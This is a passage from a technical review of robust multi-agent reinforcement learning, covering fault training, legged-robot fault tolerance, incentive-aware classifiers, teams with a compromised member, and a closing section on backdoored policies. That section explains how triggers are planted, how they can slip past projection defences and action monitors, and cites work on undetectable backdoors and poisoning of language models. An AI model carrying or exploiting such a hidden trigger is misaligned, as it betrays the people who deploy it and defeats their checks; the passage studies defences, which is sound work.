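| StarCraft, 3 units | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 114.9% | 116.7% |
| StarCraft, 5 units | 4.87 ± 0.03 | 6.08 ± 0.64 | 24.8% | 20.8% |
| StarCraft, 8 units | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 9.3% | 9.8% |

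All twelve comparisons favour MARTA, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. The sizes of the gains are much less certain. In a standard t-test on the QMIX figures, only three of the six gains are significant at the 5% level, those for SimpleTag, StarCraft with three units and StarCraft with five units. The largest gain in the table, 116.7%, is measured against a plain VDN return of 2.57 ± 3.14, so the spread between VDN runs is about as large as the gain.

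The choice of base method can matter as much as adding MARTA. In foraging, plain VDN scored 0.94 with malfunctions on 40% of steps, the same score as QMIX with MARTA at 20%. A designer with limited time might do well to try another base method first.

In SimpleTag, Mguni's group tested whether the timing of faults matters by replacing the Switcher with a random trigger that caused faults at a fixed rate in randomly chosen agents. Teams trained with the learned Switcher did much better than those trained with the random trigger. This supports the idea that training helps because the Switcher learns when to cause faults and in which agent, although the group reports the comparison for only one environment. In the same game, MARTA also beat M3DDPG, an established method that trains against worst-case opponents.

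The group then compared MARTA with EIR, a Byzantine-robust method that treats whether a teammate is adversarial as a hidden type. When the same agent malfunctioned at the same rate in training and testing, the two methods did about equally well. When any agent could malfunction at any step during testing, MARTA did better in all four environments. But MARTA's Switcher can already pick any agent during training, so the change from training to testing was probably smaller for MARTA than it sounds.

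Nearly all of these malfunctions are brief. The test samples them anew at each step. In training, the listed settings end a malfunction with a probability between 0.5 and 0.95 per step, so one lasts two steps or fewer on average unless the Switcher causes another. These results therefore provide little evidence about lasting failures, such as a joint that seizes for the rest of a shift.

The paper is a preprint from February 2026. Its experiments took 80,900 CPU-hours, which may explain why they used only three seeds. The results are enough to make selective fault training worth trying on a small simulated team. A designer who needs to know how much protection it provides would have to repeat the comparison on the actual task, with more seeds and with faults that last as long as real ones.

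### Robots that lose a motor

A robot with a permanent fault has time to notice it. The designer can train one way of moving that is tolerable with any fault, or train the robot to identify the fault and change how it moves. Suppose a four-legged robot has two gaits, with these returns:

| Gait | All motors work | One knee is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Trot | 10 | 2 |
| Three-legged walk | 6 | 6 |

If a knee fails in 10% of missions, a robot that always trots earns an average reward of 9.2, and one that always walks on three legs earns 6. A robot that knows its condition and picks the right gait averages 9.6. Always trotting therefore has an expected regret of 0.4, which is the most that identifying the fault can add to the average reward.

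Diagnosis can also do harm, because a false alarm makes a healthy robot limp and loses 4 points, as many as a correct alarm saves. If knees fail in 10% of missions, even a detector that catches every failure is worth having only if it raises a false alarm in fewer than 11% of healthy missions. This limit falls as failures become rarer, to about 1% when knees fail in 1% of missions.

Gravina and colleagues put the diagnosis inside a single policy. During training, a second network called the critic judges the robot's actions, and it can see which joint is faulty and how fast every joint is moving. The policy itself receives only what the real robot can measure, plus the shape of the terrain. To bridge the gap, the training adds a penalty:

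L = L_RL + λ · (r̂ − r)²

L_RL is the usual training loss, r is the critic's internal summary of the situation, and r̂ is the policy's estimate of that summary from the last few sensor readings. The policy therefore learns to infer the fault without producing an explicit diagnosis.

The experiments compared histories of one, two, three, five and seven readings, taken 50 times a second. Most of the improvement came from adding the second reading, and longer histories added little. This makes sense for a dead motor, which can be detected as soon as the joint fails to move towards its commanded angle. Detecting a slowly wearing gearbox might require a much longer history.

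Each motor's faults began at 25% of normal torque. Every time the robot coped well with a weak joint, that joint's torque dropped by another 1.25 percentage points, reaching zero after twenty good episodes. After training, failed knee motors were generally the hardest to handle, and the robot often switched to three legs. When a hip motor failed, the robot could still get some use out of the leg.

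Gravina's group trained every variant five times. Their full method performed closest to a version given the fault directly as input, and both the added penalty and the sensor history contributed. They also showed the real robot continuing to walk on flat ground after a rear knee lost power, but they give no success rate for the real robot, and the simulated terrain was far rougher.

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to explicitly identify which legs have failed. Its output selects one of several expert controllers, each trained for a particular failure. All the experts share their first layers, and only the selected one runs, so adding experts takes memory but no extra computation per step. The group compared this design with a single policy of similar size on a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. In simulation,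 the two performed about equally when nothing was broken, and the experts' lead grew as the failures became more severe. This is plausible, because a single network must store both the trot of a healthy robot and the dragging gait of one without working hind legs.

The experts are limited by the list of faults they are trained for. A robot with twelve motors has 4,095 possible combinations of dead motors, too many to train an expert for each. Turrisi's group keep the list short by treating a leg as failed when any of its motors fails. If a fault is missing from the list or is misdiagnosed, the robot will use a controller trained for a different condition.

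Other designs fall between these two. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives the controller a number for each joint that measures how much strength its motor has left, so a motor at 40% strength doesn't need its own fault category. It also describes AcL, which trains separate behaviours for different faults, then trains one student policy to reproduce them all. Most of this research covers only walking. *FT-WBC* (2026) extends it to a legged robot with an arm, where a weak leg also limits the arm's reach because the body has to lean and shift to help the arm.

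## Agents that pursue goals of their own

An agent with its own goals can harm a learner without gaining anything from the harm. For example, one delivery robot may occupy a shared charging bay while another, the learner, runs flat. A designer could protect the learner by training it against a saboteur, but it would mostly practise against attacks that no parcel company has a reason to make. If the designer has a rough idea of the other agent's goals, training can leave those attacks out and preserve more of the learner's ordinary performance. If nobody knows those goals, or which teammate has stopped cooperating, the learner has to infer as much as it can from behaviour.

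### The case against pure hostility

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue in *Adversaries with Incentives* that realistic opponents of an image classifier are much more likely to promote their own interests than to oppose the learner in every case. A seller may doctor a photograph to make a worn item look new, but gains nothing by making a new one look worn. An employee who tries to fool a face recognition system wants a higher clearance than their own. Even a vandal who wants to disrupt traffic gains more from making a stop sign look like a yield sign than from making "no left turn" look like "right turn only". Standard adversarial training instead assumes that the opponent gains from any wrong label, so with ten classes the classifier has to defend against nine wrong labels at once for every image.

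The idea comes from strategic classification, the study of people who alter their data to get a favourable decision, such as approval for a loan. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of this field, cites a finding by Levanon and Rosenfeld that a classifier trained without regard to incentives performs poorly when people respond to it strategically.

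A prior over opponents' behaviour can become wrong as soon as they see the learner's policy and adapt. Modelling their incentives instead can avoid this problem, because the incentives may well stay the same, and training can then recompute the opponents' best response every time the learner changes.

### Utility matrices and uncertainty sets

Ehrenberg's group describe an opponent by a matrix u(y, y′), which gives its gain when the classifier assigns label y′ to an image whose true label is y. For the seller, with three classes, the matrix is:

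| True condition | Classified as worn | Classified as good | Classified as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pure adversary would have a 1 in all six off-diagonal entries, whereas the seller benefits from only three of those errors. The seller's interests can even agree with the learner's. If the classifier mistakes a new item for a worn one, a seller who alters the photograph until the classifier labels it "new" has corrected the error.

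Given a classifier f and an image x, the opponent chooses the change

δᵤ = arg max over δ in Δ of u(y, f(x + δ))

where Δ is the set of changes it can make. In the experiments, it can shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The pure adversary has the same Δ, so the two opponents differ only in what they want.

The designer rarely knows u exactly. Strategic training, the group's method, therefore uses an incentive uncertainty set U, which contains every utility matrix the designer considers plausible, and looks for the classifier with the lowest error against the worst opponent in the set:

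min over f of max over u in U of E[ ℓ(y, f(x + δᵤ)) ]

The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If U contains every matrix with entries between 0 and 1, the result is ordinary adversarial training. U then includes the pure adversary's matrix, so the worst opponent in U does at least as much damage as the pure adversary. No opponent can do more, because the pure adversary already causes an error on every image where some change in Δ would cause one.

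The same argument applies to any set, however small, that includes the pure adversary. A designer who adds the pure adversary to U as a precaution loses all the benefit that the other entries might have provided.

### What knowing the incentives is worth

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. After normal training, a standard network classified 93.1% of unaltered test images correctly. After adversarial training, it classified 79.8% of those images correctly, and 45.5% under attack from a pure adversary.

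The adversarially trained network did much better against opponents with narrower aims. Its accuracy averaged 69.9% when one wrong label per class was useful to the opponent, and 58.5% when three were. Accuracy also depended heavily on which labels were useful. With one useful label per class, it ranged from 59.8% against the hardest opponent to 77.3% against the easiest.

The next table compares strategic training with adversarial training on the same network. Entries are percentages of images classified correctly.

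| What training assumes | No attack | Assumed opponent | Adversarially trained network, same opponent | Pure adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error helps the opponent | 79.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| One known target per class | 90.6 | 76.6 | 68.6 | 30.2 |
| Targets in the same category (dog to cat) | 78.9 | 52.5 | 49.6 | 40.7 |
| Targets in the other category (dog to truck) | 85.1 | 73.4 | 67.4 | 33.4 |

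The last two rows involve very few assumptions about the opponent. The 48 possible errors across categories are much easier to defend against than the 42 within a category, because a small change rarely makes a dog look like a truck. A designer gains most from learning that the opponent does not benefit from the errors that are easiest to cause.

The gain looks even larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but part of it is suspect. With one known target per class, strategic training raised accuracy under attack from 50.5% to 76.4%. On unaltered images, the same network scored only 53.9%, while a normally trained one scored 74.1%. A classifier should not do better on images altered to fool it, so the attack probably reveals the correct class. If an opponent pushes every dog image towards "cat", and few other classes have "cat" as their target, a network that detects the push can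 guess that the image shows a dog. An opponent who attacked only some images, or varied the targets, would remove most of this advantage.

### What a wrong guess costs

The last column of the table shows that, against a pure adversary, every form of strategic training was 5 to 15 percentage points weaker than adversarial training. An opponent who knows what the designer assumed can do more damage. Ehrenberg's group tested this on another network, trained on the assumption that targets lie in the other category. Against the expected opponent, it scored 69.8%, compared with 56.8% for adversarial training. When the opponent attacked within the category, it scored 23.8%, compared with 46.4% for adversarial training.

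The designer therefore gains 13.0 points if the assumption is right and loses 22.6 if it is wrong. If every image is attacked, making the assumption helps on average only if the designer is at least 63% sure of it. The threshold is lower when many images are unaltered, because the strategically trained network was also 12.6 points better on those.

A designer can hedge against assuming the wrong opponent by training the network partly against the assumed opponent and partly against randomly chosen others. Even when the others took up 80% of training, this network did better against the assumed opponent than an adversarially trained network did. But against the worst of all the single-target opponents, it did worse than the adversarially trained network at every setting.

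A designer can also infer what an opponent wants from its past attacks. In simulations where the designer knew how many targets each class had, Ehrenberg and colleagues recovered the whole utility matrix from the errors of a normally trained classifier. With an adversarially trained one, they could identify the target from the errors in only 54% of single-target attacks, because many attacks failed and left the image with some other wrong label. Comparing each altered image with its original identified the target every time, but a designer seldom has the originals.

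In reinforcement learning, the matrix becomes a reward function over states and actions. A designer could put the other company's reward for parcels into the simulator, train that company's robots on it, and train the learner among them. But a small error in the assumed reward can reverse the result. The sponsored rock-paper-scissors player stayed with paper against a learner that always plays scissors, because the sponsor paid 3 points for playing paper. If the sponsor actually pays 1.9 points, losing with paper is worth 0.9, which is less than winning with rock. The player then switches to rock, so the learner loses every round instead of winning every round.

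### Which teammate has changed sides

The members of a team normally share a reward, so the designer doesn't have to specify a rival's incentives. But one member may stop pursuing that reward, and the others don't know which. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a game with hidden types. At the start of each episode, every agent receives a type, 0 for cooperative or 1 for adversarial. An adversary chooses the actions of any type 1 agent for the whole episode. Li's group assume there is at most one such agent.

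Earlier methods choose a policy that is good on average over the types, using only the probabilities p(θ) known in advance:

max over π of Σ p(θ) [ min over π̂ of V_θ(π, π̂) ]

Here θ lists each agent's type and π̂ is the adversary's policy. Game theorists call this the ex ante view. Li's group replace p(θ) with p(θ | H), the probability of each type given the history H that an agent has observed. This is the ex interim view, which lets an agent cooperate closely with the teammates it trusts while guarding against the one it suspects.

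Suppose a table-carrying robot has a 5% chance of being compromised, and a compromised robot stops at 60% of doorways while a loyal one stops at 10%. Each stop multiplies the odds of compromise by 6. The probability that the robot is compromised rises to 24% after one stop, 65% after two and 92% after three.

Li's group prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well against a worst-case adversary as the ex ante policy, because the belief converges to the true type. This convergence requires the compromised agent to behave differently from a loyal one. If a compromised robot stops at 10% of doorways, as loyal robots do, and then drops the table on the stairs, its teammates get no warning. Episodes are also finite, so the team may lose before it has seen enough to identify the compromised agent.

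Calculating the belief exactly requires the policies of the other agents, which a deployed agent doesn't have. The group's algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, therefore trains a neural network to estimate the belief from the history. (Mguni's group compared this algorithm with MARTA under the name EIR.) The simulator provides the true types during training, and these are used to correct the network's estimates. The adversary learns faster than the team, so the team always practises against something close to the best attack on its current policy.

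Li and colleagues tested the method on a small matrix game, level-based foraging and a StarCraft battle, with five training runs each. They attacked every team member in turn with a newly trained adversary, and also tried random teammates, corrupted observations and attacks trained against other methods. Averaged over all of these, EIR-MAPPO beat the earlier methods by 5.8% in the matrix game, 5.9% in foraging and 25.5% in StarCraft.

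The StarCraft games show how beliefs help a team with a compromised member. In one game, a compromised unit advanced towards the enemy, and two damaged teammates without beliefs behaved as if help had arrived. They fell back to draw the enemy after them, which left a third teammate exposed, and the enemy immediately destroyed it. Teams trained with beliefs kept focusing their fire on one enemy at a time and moved healthy units forward to shield damaged ones.

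### Sorting adversaries by the damage they do

EIR-MAPPO treats the adversary's identity as uncertain but assumes that the adversary always tries to minimize the team's return. Kazari and Dán drop that assumption in BATPAL, short for Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning. They define an agent's type as a number between 0 and 1 that stands for its private reward function. An agent of type 0 shares the team's goal, an agent of type 1 wants the team to fail, and agents of the types in between have other goals. The adversary controls one team member, called the victim. The objective is to minimize the expected regret over victims and types, which Kazari and Dán call Bayesian regret. Below, V(π, ρ) is the return when the team follows policy π and the victim follows the adversary's policy ρ.

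Nobody can train against infinitely many reward functions, and teammates cannot observe a private reward anyway. They can only observe its effects. BATPAL therefore sorts adversaries by how much they would hurt a reference team π₀, which has trained without any adversary:

severity(ρ) = (V_max − V(π₀, ρ)) / (V_max − V_min)

V_max is the reference team's return when everyone cooperates, and V_min is its return under the worst adversary. In 2s3z, a StarCraft battle with five units on the team, these are 15.3 and 4. An adversary that lowers the return to 8 removes 7.3 of the 11.3 points between them, so its severity is 7.3/11.3, or 0.65. BATPAL divides the severity range into K equal classes, and with K = 4 this adversary belongs to class 3.

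For each class, training looks for the adversary that hurts the current team most while its effect on the reference team stays within the limits of the class:

min over ρ of V(π, ρ), subject to l ≤ V(π₀, ρ) ≤ h

For class 3 in this battle, the lower limit l on V(π₀, ρ) is about 6.8 and the upper limit h is about 9.7. The adversary therefore has to play in two environments, one with each team. The algorithm adds a penalty that rises steeply as V(π₀, ρ) approaches either limit. If the value falls outside the limits, the algorithm first adjusts the adversary to bring it back within them.

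One round of training runs as follows:

1. Draw a victim and a severity class, or draw "no adversary".
2. Play episodes with the current team and, if there is an adversary, also with the reference team.
3. Correct the belief network, which estimates from an agent's history who the victim is and which class the adversary belongs to.
4. Improve the team's policy, which receives this belief as an input.
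5. Improve the adversary for the drawn class.

With five units and four classes, the belief covers 21 possibilities, including the one in which everybody is loyal.

Severity measures effects, so a broken unit, a selfish agent and a half-hearted saboteur can all fall into the same class. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess any agent's reward function. But BATPAL never represents agents' goals, so it cannot predict that a selfish teammate would cooperate again if the reward changed.

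Kazari and Dán prove that adversaries with different effects must also behave differently, which is what lets a team tell them apart. If the reference team's returns against two adversaries differ by D, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the average divergence between their action probabilities is at least

(1 − γ)² D² / 2

For γ = 0.99 and D = 50, this is 0.125 per step, so an observer who sees every state and action needs at most about 8 steps, on average, to shift the odds between them by a factor of 2.7. For D = 5, the upper limit is 800 steps. The team may need far fewer steps, but these limits suggest that neighbouring classes can be hard to separate.

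### A bound that an undefended team also meets

The main theoretical result limits the regret of a policy π_k trained for class k. Against any adversary ρ in that class,

Regret(π_k, ρ) ≤ (k/K) (V_max − V_min)

In the StarCraft battle with four classes, a policy for class 1 can lose at most 2.8 of the 11.3 points, and a policy for class 2 at most 5.65. Kazari and Dán argue for having several classes because with a single class the limit is always 11.3.

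The proof compares π_k with the reference team. Since π_k has the best worst case in its class, its return is at least the reference team's worst return in that class. By the definition of severity, that worst return is at least V_max − (k/K)(V_max − V_min). No policy can earn more than V_max, so the regret is at most (k/K)(V_max − V_min).

But the reference team, which has no defence, meets the same bound by the same definition. The result therefore shows that training for a known class is no worse, in this sense, than doing nothing. It does not show whether training is better, so support for BATPAL has to come from experiments. Adding classes does not tighten the bound much, because k/K is the severity rounded up to the next class boundary. For an adversary of severity 0.5, the bound is half the range with two, four or a hundred classes. The bound also requires the designer to know the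 class, whereas the deployed team has only a belief about it.

### How close BATPAL comes to no regret

Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with three other defences. EIR-MAPPO estimates which agents are compromised, RAP trains against a population of adversaries, and Gen-Maxmin trains against an adversary that sabotages half of its steps and cooperates on the rest. The table below shows the percentage of games won in 2s3z. Its last column is for a defender that is given the adversary's type and was trained against it.

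| Attack | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | No defence | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| Severity 1 | 66 | 49 | 84 | 79 | 58 | 96 |
| Severity 2 | 55 | 12 | 18 | 39 | 11 | 94 |
| Severity 3 | 60 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 73 |
| Severity 4 | 70 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 73 |
| From EIR-MAPPO's training | 38 | 20 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 65 |
| From Gen-Maxmin's training | 50 | 15 | 64 | 47 | 8 | 69 |
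| From RAP's training | 51 | 19 | 1 | 58 | 0 | 64 |
| ACT (lowest team return) | 72 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 75 |
| DYN-1 (harm, partly disguised) | 52 | 27 | 12 | 21 | 10 | 83 |
| DYN-2 (harm, more disguised) | 71 | 56 | 57 | 74 | 38 | 90 |

BATPAL is the best all-round defence in this table, winning 58.5% of games on average over the ten attacks, compared with 37.2% for RAP and 12.5% for the undefended team. Four of the attacks come from BATPAL's own training, which favours it, but it still leads RAP by 56% to 40% on the other six.

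The paper also claims "almost no-regret performance" against various unseen attacks. In this battle the description fits ACT, where BATPAL wins 72% and the informed defender 75%, but not DYN-1, where they win 52% and 83%. The gap is widest at severity 2, a class BATPAL trained on, where it wins 55% and the informed defender 94%. Part of that gap may come from the informed defender's specialised practice, but at severity 4, where it has the same advantage, the gap is only 3 points. A likely explanation is that a blatant saboteur is quick to identify, while a moderate one is hard to distinguish from a loyal unit that is playing badly.

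Kazari and Dán write that BATPAL almost always beats the other defences on the attacks those defences trained against. In this battle, it does so for one of the three. Gen-Maxmin wins 64% of games against the attack it trained against, while BATPAL wins 50%. Each figure has an error of about 3 points, based on 50 games for each of five victims, so chance in the test games can't explain the difference. RAP also beats BATPAL against the attack RAP trained against, by 58% to 51%, but that difference could be due to chance.

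Averages over the ten attacks show where the claim of almost no regret holds. StarCraft scores are percentages of games won, and the other scores are returns rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

| Environment | No defence | Best rival | BATPAL | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 2s3z, 5 units | 12.5 | 37.2 | 58.5 | 78.2 |
| Foraging, 5 agents | 20.2 | 33.8 | 42.8 | 60.4 |
| Spread, 3 agents | 62.5 | 65.0 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
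| StarCraft MMM, 10 units | 49.9 | 81.7 | 88.1 | 92.3 |

In Spread, where agents must cover a set of landmarks, and in the larger StarCraft battle, BATPAL comes within about 4 points of the informed defender. In the other two environments it falls short by 18 and 20 points. An undefended team also suffers most in those two, so the claim is weakest where a defence is most needed. True regret may be larger than these gaps, because the informed defender is an imperfect trained network. In foraging, for example, BATPAL beats it 59 to 53 against DYN-2.

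BATPAL's lead over RAP under attack varied across two further StarCraft maps. BATPAL won 91% of games on one map and RAP won 80%. On the other, with eleven units, BATPAL won 61% and RAP won 59%.

All ten attackers have the goal of harming the team. Some hide this goal, and one attacks only half the time, but none resembles the delivery robot, which has its own task and harms others only when they are in its way. BATPAL's formal model includes such agents, and they may well be easier for a team to handle than saboteurs, but these experiments don't test that.

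### More classes and more victims

In 2s3z, BATPAL's win rate against ACT rose from 16% with three classes to 72% with four and 79% with five. The 56-point jump from one extra class is hard to explain, and without figures for the variation between training runs, chance can't be ruled out. The differences were much smaller in the other environments. A designer should probably try several values of K, the number of classes, and repeat the training for each.

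BATPAL took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as an ordinary team, slightly longer than the other defences. The computation required rises steeply if several members can be compromised at once, because the belief would have to cover every possible group of victims in every severity class, and a team of ten has 120 possible groups of three. Kazari and Dán trained one team of ten for three victims. Against ACT, it won 32% of games when two members were compromised and none when three were. The other defences also won none with three compromised. This model assumes that one adversary controls all the victims. A coalition of selfish members requires a different model, such as (k,t)-robustness.

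### When the true answer makes the team worse

Kazari and Dán also trained versions of BATPAL with parts removed or replaced. Two of them changed the belief. One team had no belief at all, and another received the true victim and severity class in place of its own estimate. In 2s3z, the percentages of games won were:

| Version | No attack | ACT | DYN-1 | From Gen-Maxmin's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
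| Estimated belief | 98 | 72 | 52 | 50 |
| No belief | 96 | 33 | 30 | 36 |
| True victim and class | 100 | 34 | 42 | 39 |

The team that was given the true answer did barely better against ACT than the team without a belief. In Spread, the true answer lowered the team's score against ACT and Gen-Maxmin's attack but raised it from 67 to 78 against DYN-1.

Kazari and Dán's explanation is that the class records an attack's severity but not its kind. In training, each class has a single adversary that changes only gradually, so a team that always receives the correct class can learn one fixed reply to each. When the team meets an unfamiliar adversary of the same severity, the class is still correct but the reply may be wrong. The estimated belief is based on what the adversary has done, so an unfamiliar adversary produces an unfamiliar mixture of probabilities. A team trained on uncertain estimates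 may also have learned to rely on them less.

This doesn't contradict Li's theorem, which concerns exact solutions and the worst adversary of each type. It is more like the result for the humanoid runner, which also did worse against an unfamiliar adversary when it had more information.

Replacing the severity classes with four fixed adversaries, each trained to balance harm and disguise differently, also weakened the team. The team won 42% of games against ACT, 14% against DYN-1 and 19% against Gen-Maxmin's attack. Training against varied opponents was evidently not enough when they could not adapt to the team.

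## Components trained to serve someone else's goal

A team can learn to distrust a member whose behaviour changes, but there may be no such warning with a purchased policy. Its maker can train it to perform well except in the presence of a trigger that only the maker knows. The buyer's learner then contains a component that serves someone else's goal. An adviser can likewise be honest until lying benefits it. A learner that imitates a person can develop the same problem without anyone planting it, by adopting a hypothesis that predicts the person correctly until an error would have serious consequences.

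Ordinary testing misses all of these. Suppose one purchased policy in a thousand has a backdoor, and that without the trigger it passes a series of tests with the same probability p as a clean policy. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

P(backdoor | pass) = 0.001p / (0.001p + 0.999p) = 0.001

so the buyer knows exactly as much as before, however long the series was. To learn more, the buyer has to hit on the trigger by luck or examine something other than performance.

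### Backdoored policies

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, define the threat as a pair (π†, f). The backdoor policy π† acts like an optimal policy in every state that normal operation reaches. The trigger function f takes the history so far and returns a change to what the agent sees. At step t the agent observes

s†ₜ = sₜ + f(s₀, …, sₜ)

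and acts on s†ₜ, while the world moves on from the true state sₜ. This resembles the corrupted observations of the state-adversarial process, except that the attacker has also prepared the policy's reaction to them.

A single triggered step can greatly reduce the return. In a small example from the same paper, the correct action earns nothing at first and 1 on every later step, while the triggered action earns 1 immediately and nothing later. With γ = 0.99, the trigger cuts the return from 99 to 1. But the reward on the triggered step rises from 0 to 1, so a monitor that tracks only immediate rewards would record an improvement at that step.

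Researchers have trained policies with backdoors for Atari games, two-player contests and the control of mobile networks. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) presents a method for detecting and mitigating backdoors in competitive games. The opponent triggers these backdoors with a sequence of ordinary moves. The victim's observations are accurate, so a defence that cleans up observations would have nothing to remove.

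### Projecting onto the safe states

Bharti's group assume a buyer who cannot afford to retrain the policy but can run it for a while where nobody can insert a trigger, like a car on a closed test track. Their defence has four steps:

1. Run the policy in the clean environment and record n states.
2. Calculate the directions in which those states vary, and how much they vary along each.
3. Keep the d directions with the most variation. These span the safe subspace E.
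4. During use, project every observation onto E before passing it to the policy.

For example, suppose the two wheels of a robot always turn at equal speeds in clean runs. The safe subspace is then the line on which both readings are equal. If the true reading is (5, 5) and a trigger adds (−2, 2), the policy would see (3, 7), but projection restores (5, 5). In general, if f is perpendicular to E, then

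Proj(s + f) = Proj(s) + Proj(f) = Proj(s)

and the trigger disappears completely. What remains is the harm that projection does to clean observations, plus the error from estimating E with limited data. Bharti's group prove that, with high probability,

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

V* is the optimal value without triggers, and V is the value of the sanitised policy under attack. The λs are the variances along the discarded directions, D is the number of values in an observation, and L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities change with its input. The error ε shrinks as n grows, but the n needed for a given ε is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

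The bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, but the bound multiplies the root by 10,000L. It is therefore informative only when L times the root is below 0.01. The guarantee is strongest when clean states do not vary along the discarded directions, because the first term is then zero.

The two Atari experiments came close to that ideal. In a boxing game whose state is 32 bytes of memory, the trigger used a byte that is always zero in normal play, and two dozen clean samples were enough to restore the policy's performance. In Breakout, where an observation has 28,224 values, the trigger was a small square in a corner of the picture, and recovery took tens of thousands of samples. The choice of d mattered in both games because too small a subspace discarded information the policy needed, while too large a subspace allowed the trigger to work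 again.

Projection can also erase a real event if it never occurred on the test track. For example, a pedestrian in unusual clothing may lie outside E because, like a trigger, they never appeared on the track.

### Triggers that look like ordinary data

The proof requires the trigger to be perpendicular to E, but an attacker has no reason to choose one that is. If the trigger adds (2, 2) to wheel readings of (5, 5), the result is (7, 7), which lies on the safe line and so reaches the policy unchanged.

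In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using recorded data from a mobile network. Operators increasingly buy the policies that control such networks from outside vendors. The policy in the experiment chose between a harmless and a harmful action, and each observation held eight signals over 20 time steps, or 160 values. The group planted backdoors by four known methods and kept 20 of the 160 directions in the observation space.

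When the triggers lay only in the discarded directions, projection recovered all of the lost return for all four methods. This result adds little evidence, since the algebra above already guarantees something very close to it. The more useful test let each trigger alter the signals that the policy relies on.

| Backdoor method | Share of trigger outside the safe subspace | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
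|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

(The share is the length of the trigger's outside part divided by its whole length.)

The autoencoder is a neural network trained on clean observations to compress its input and rebuild it. It can represent curved sets of normal states, whereas projection can represent only flat ones, and this probably explains its success. But nobody designed these triggers to get past an autoencoder. An attacker who knew about the defence would look for a trigger that the network rebuilds accurately.

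Projection also depends on estimating the safe subspace from observations that don't contain the trigger. When 10% of those observations contained it, projection's recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the trigger had become one of the "safe" directions.

Other defences examine the policy instead of its input. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) looks for the backdoor in the network's internal activity, and assumes the defender has the network's weights and the original environment. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) monitors the policy's actions during use, on the grounds that backdoor training detectably shifts their distribution. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also works during use, checking at each step.

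These methods rely on traces that current attacks happen to leave. A policy that matched a clean one exactly on normal states, as in Bharti's definition, would show no drift until someone triggered it. A monitor might then detect the attack one step too late, which in the example above would lose 98 of the 99 points.

### Removing what nobody can detect

Detection cannot catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. For certain training algorithms, the backdoor stays hidden even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. The theorems cover supervised learning, but there is little reason to expect policy networks, which map observations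 to actions, to be exempt.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, reply that a defender may not need to detect a backdoor in order to remove it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and is harmless if there are none. Their starting point is a trick for repairing unreliable programs. Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo n but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, draw a random number u and calculate

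P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

where each P( ) is one call to the program. The u cancels, so the answer is right whenever all three calls are, which happens about 61% of the time. The majority answer over 101 draws is right about 99% of the time. The user never finds out where the errors were.

The same idea works against a backdoor because an attacker can choose the input x but not the random shift r. For a linear function, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), so a defender can estimate f(x) without querying the model at x. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the query points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input. A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs is seldom wrong at these points, even if it has a backdoor. Averaging over points close to x, a common defence against small perturbations, lacks this protection because the attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x.

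The guarantees depend on the function that gives the correct answers. If it is close to a linear or polynomial function, the method gives a safe answer for one input at a time. If it is close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees, the method produces an entire clean model. The defender needs no access to the code or weights and makes no assumption about the supplied model that it cannot check. However, few control tasks have a correct action that is a low-degree polynomial of the observation. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work in practice. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the policy's own actions determine which inputs are ordinary.

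What a defender can do about a backdoor also depends on how it was installed. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who work only through the labels of the training data. Their attack succeeds only if the model learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not.

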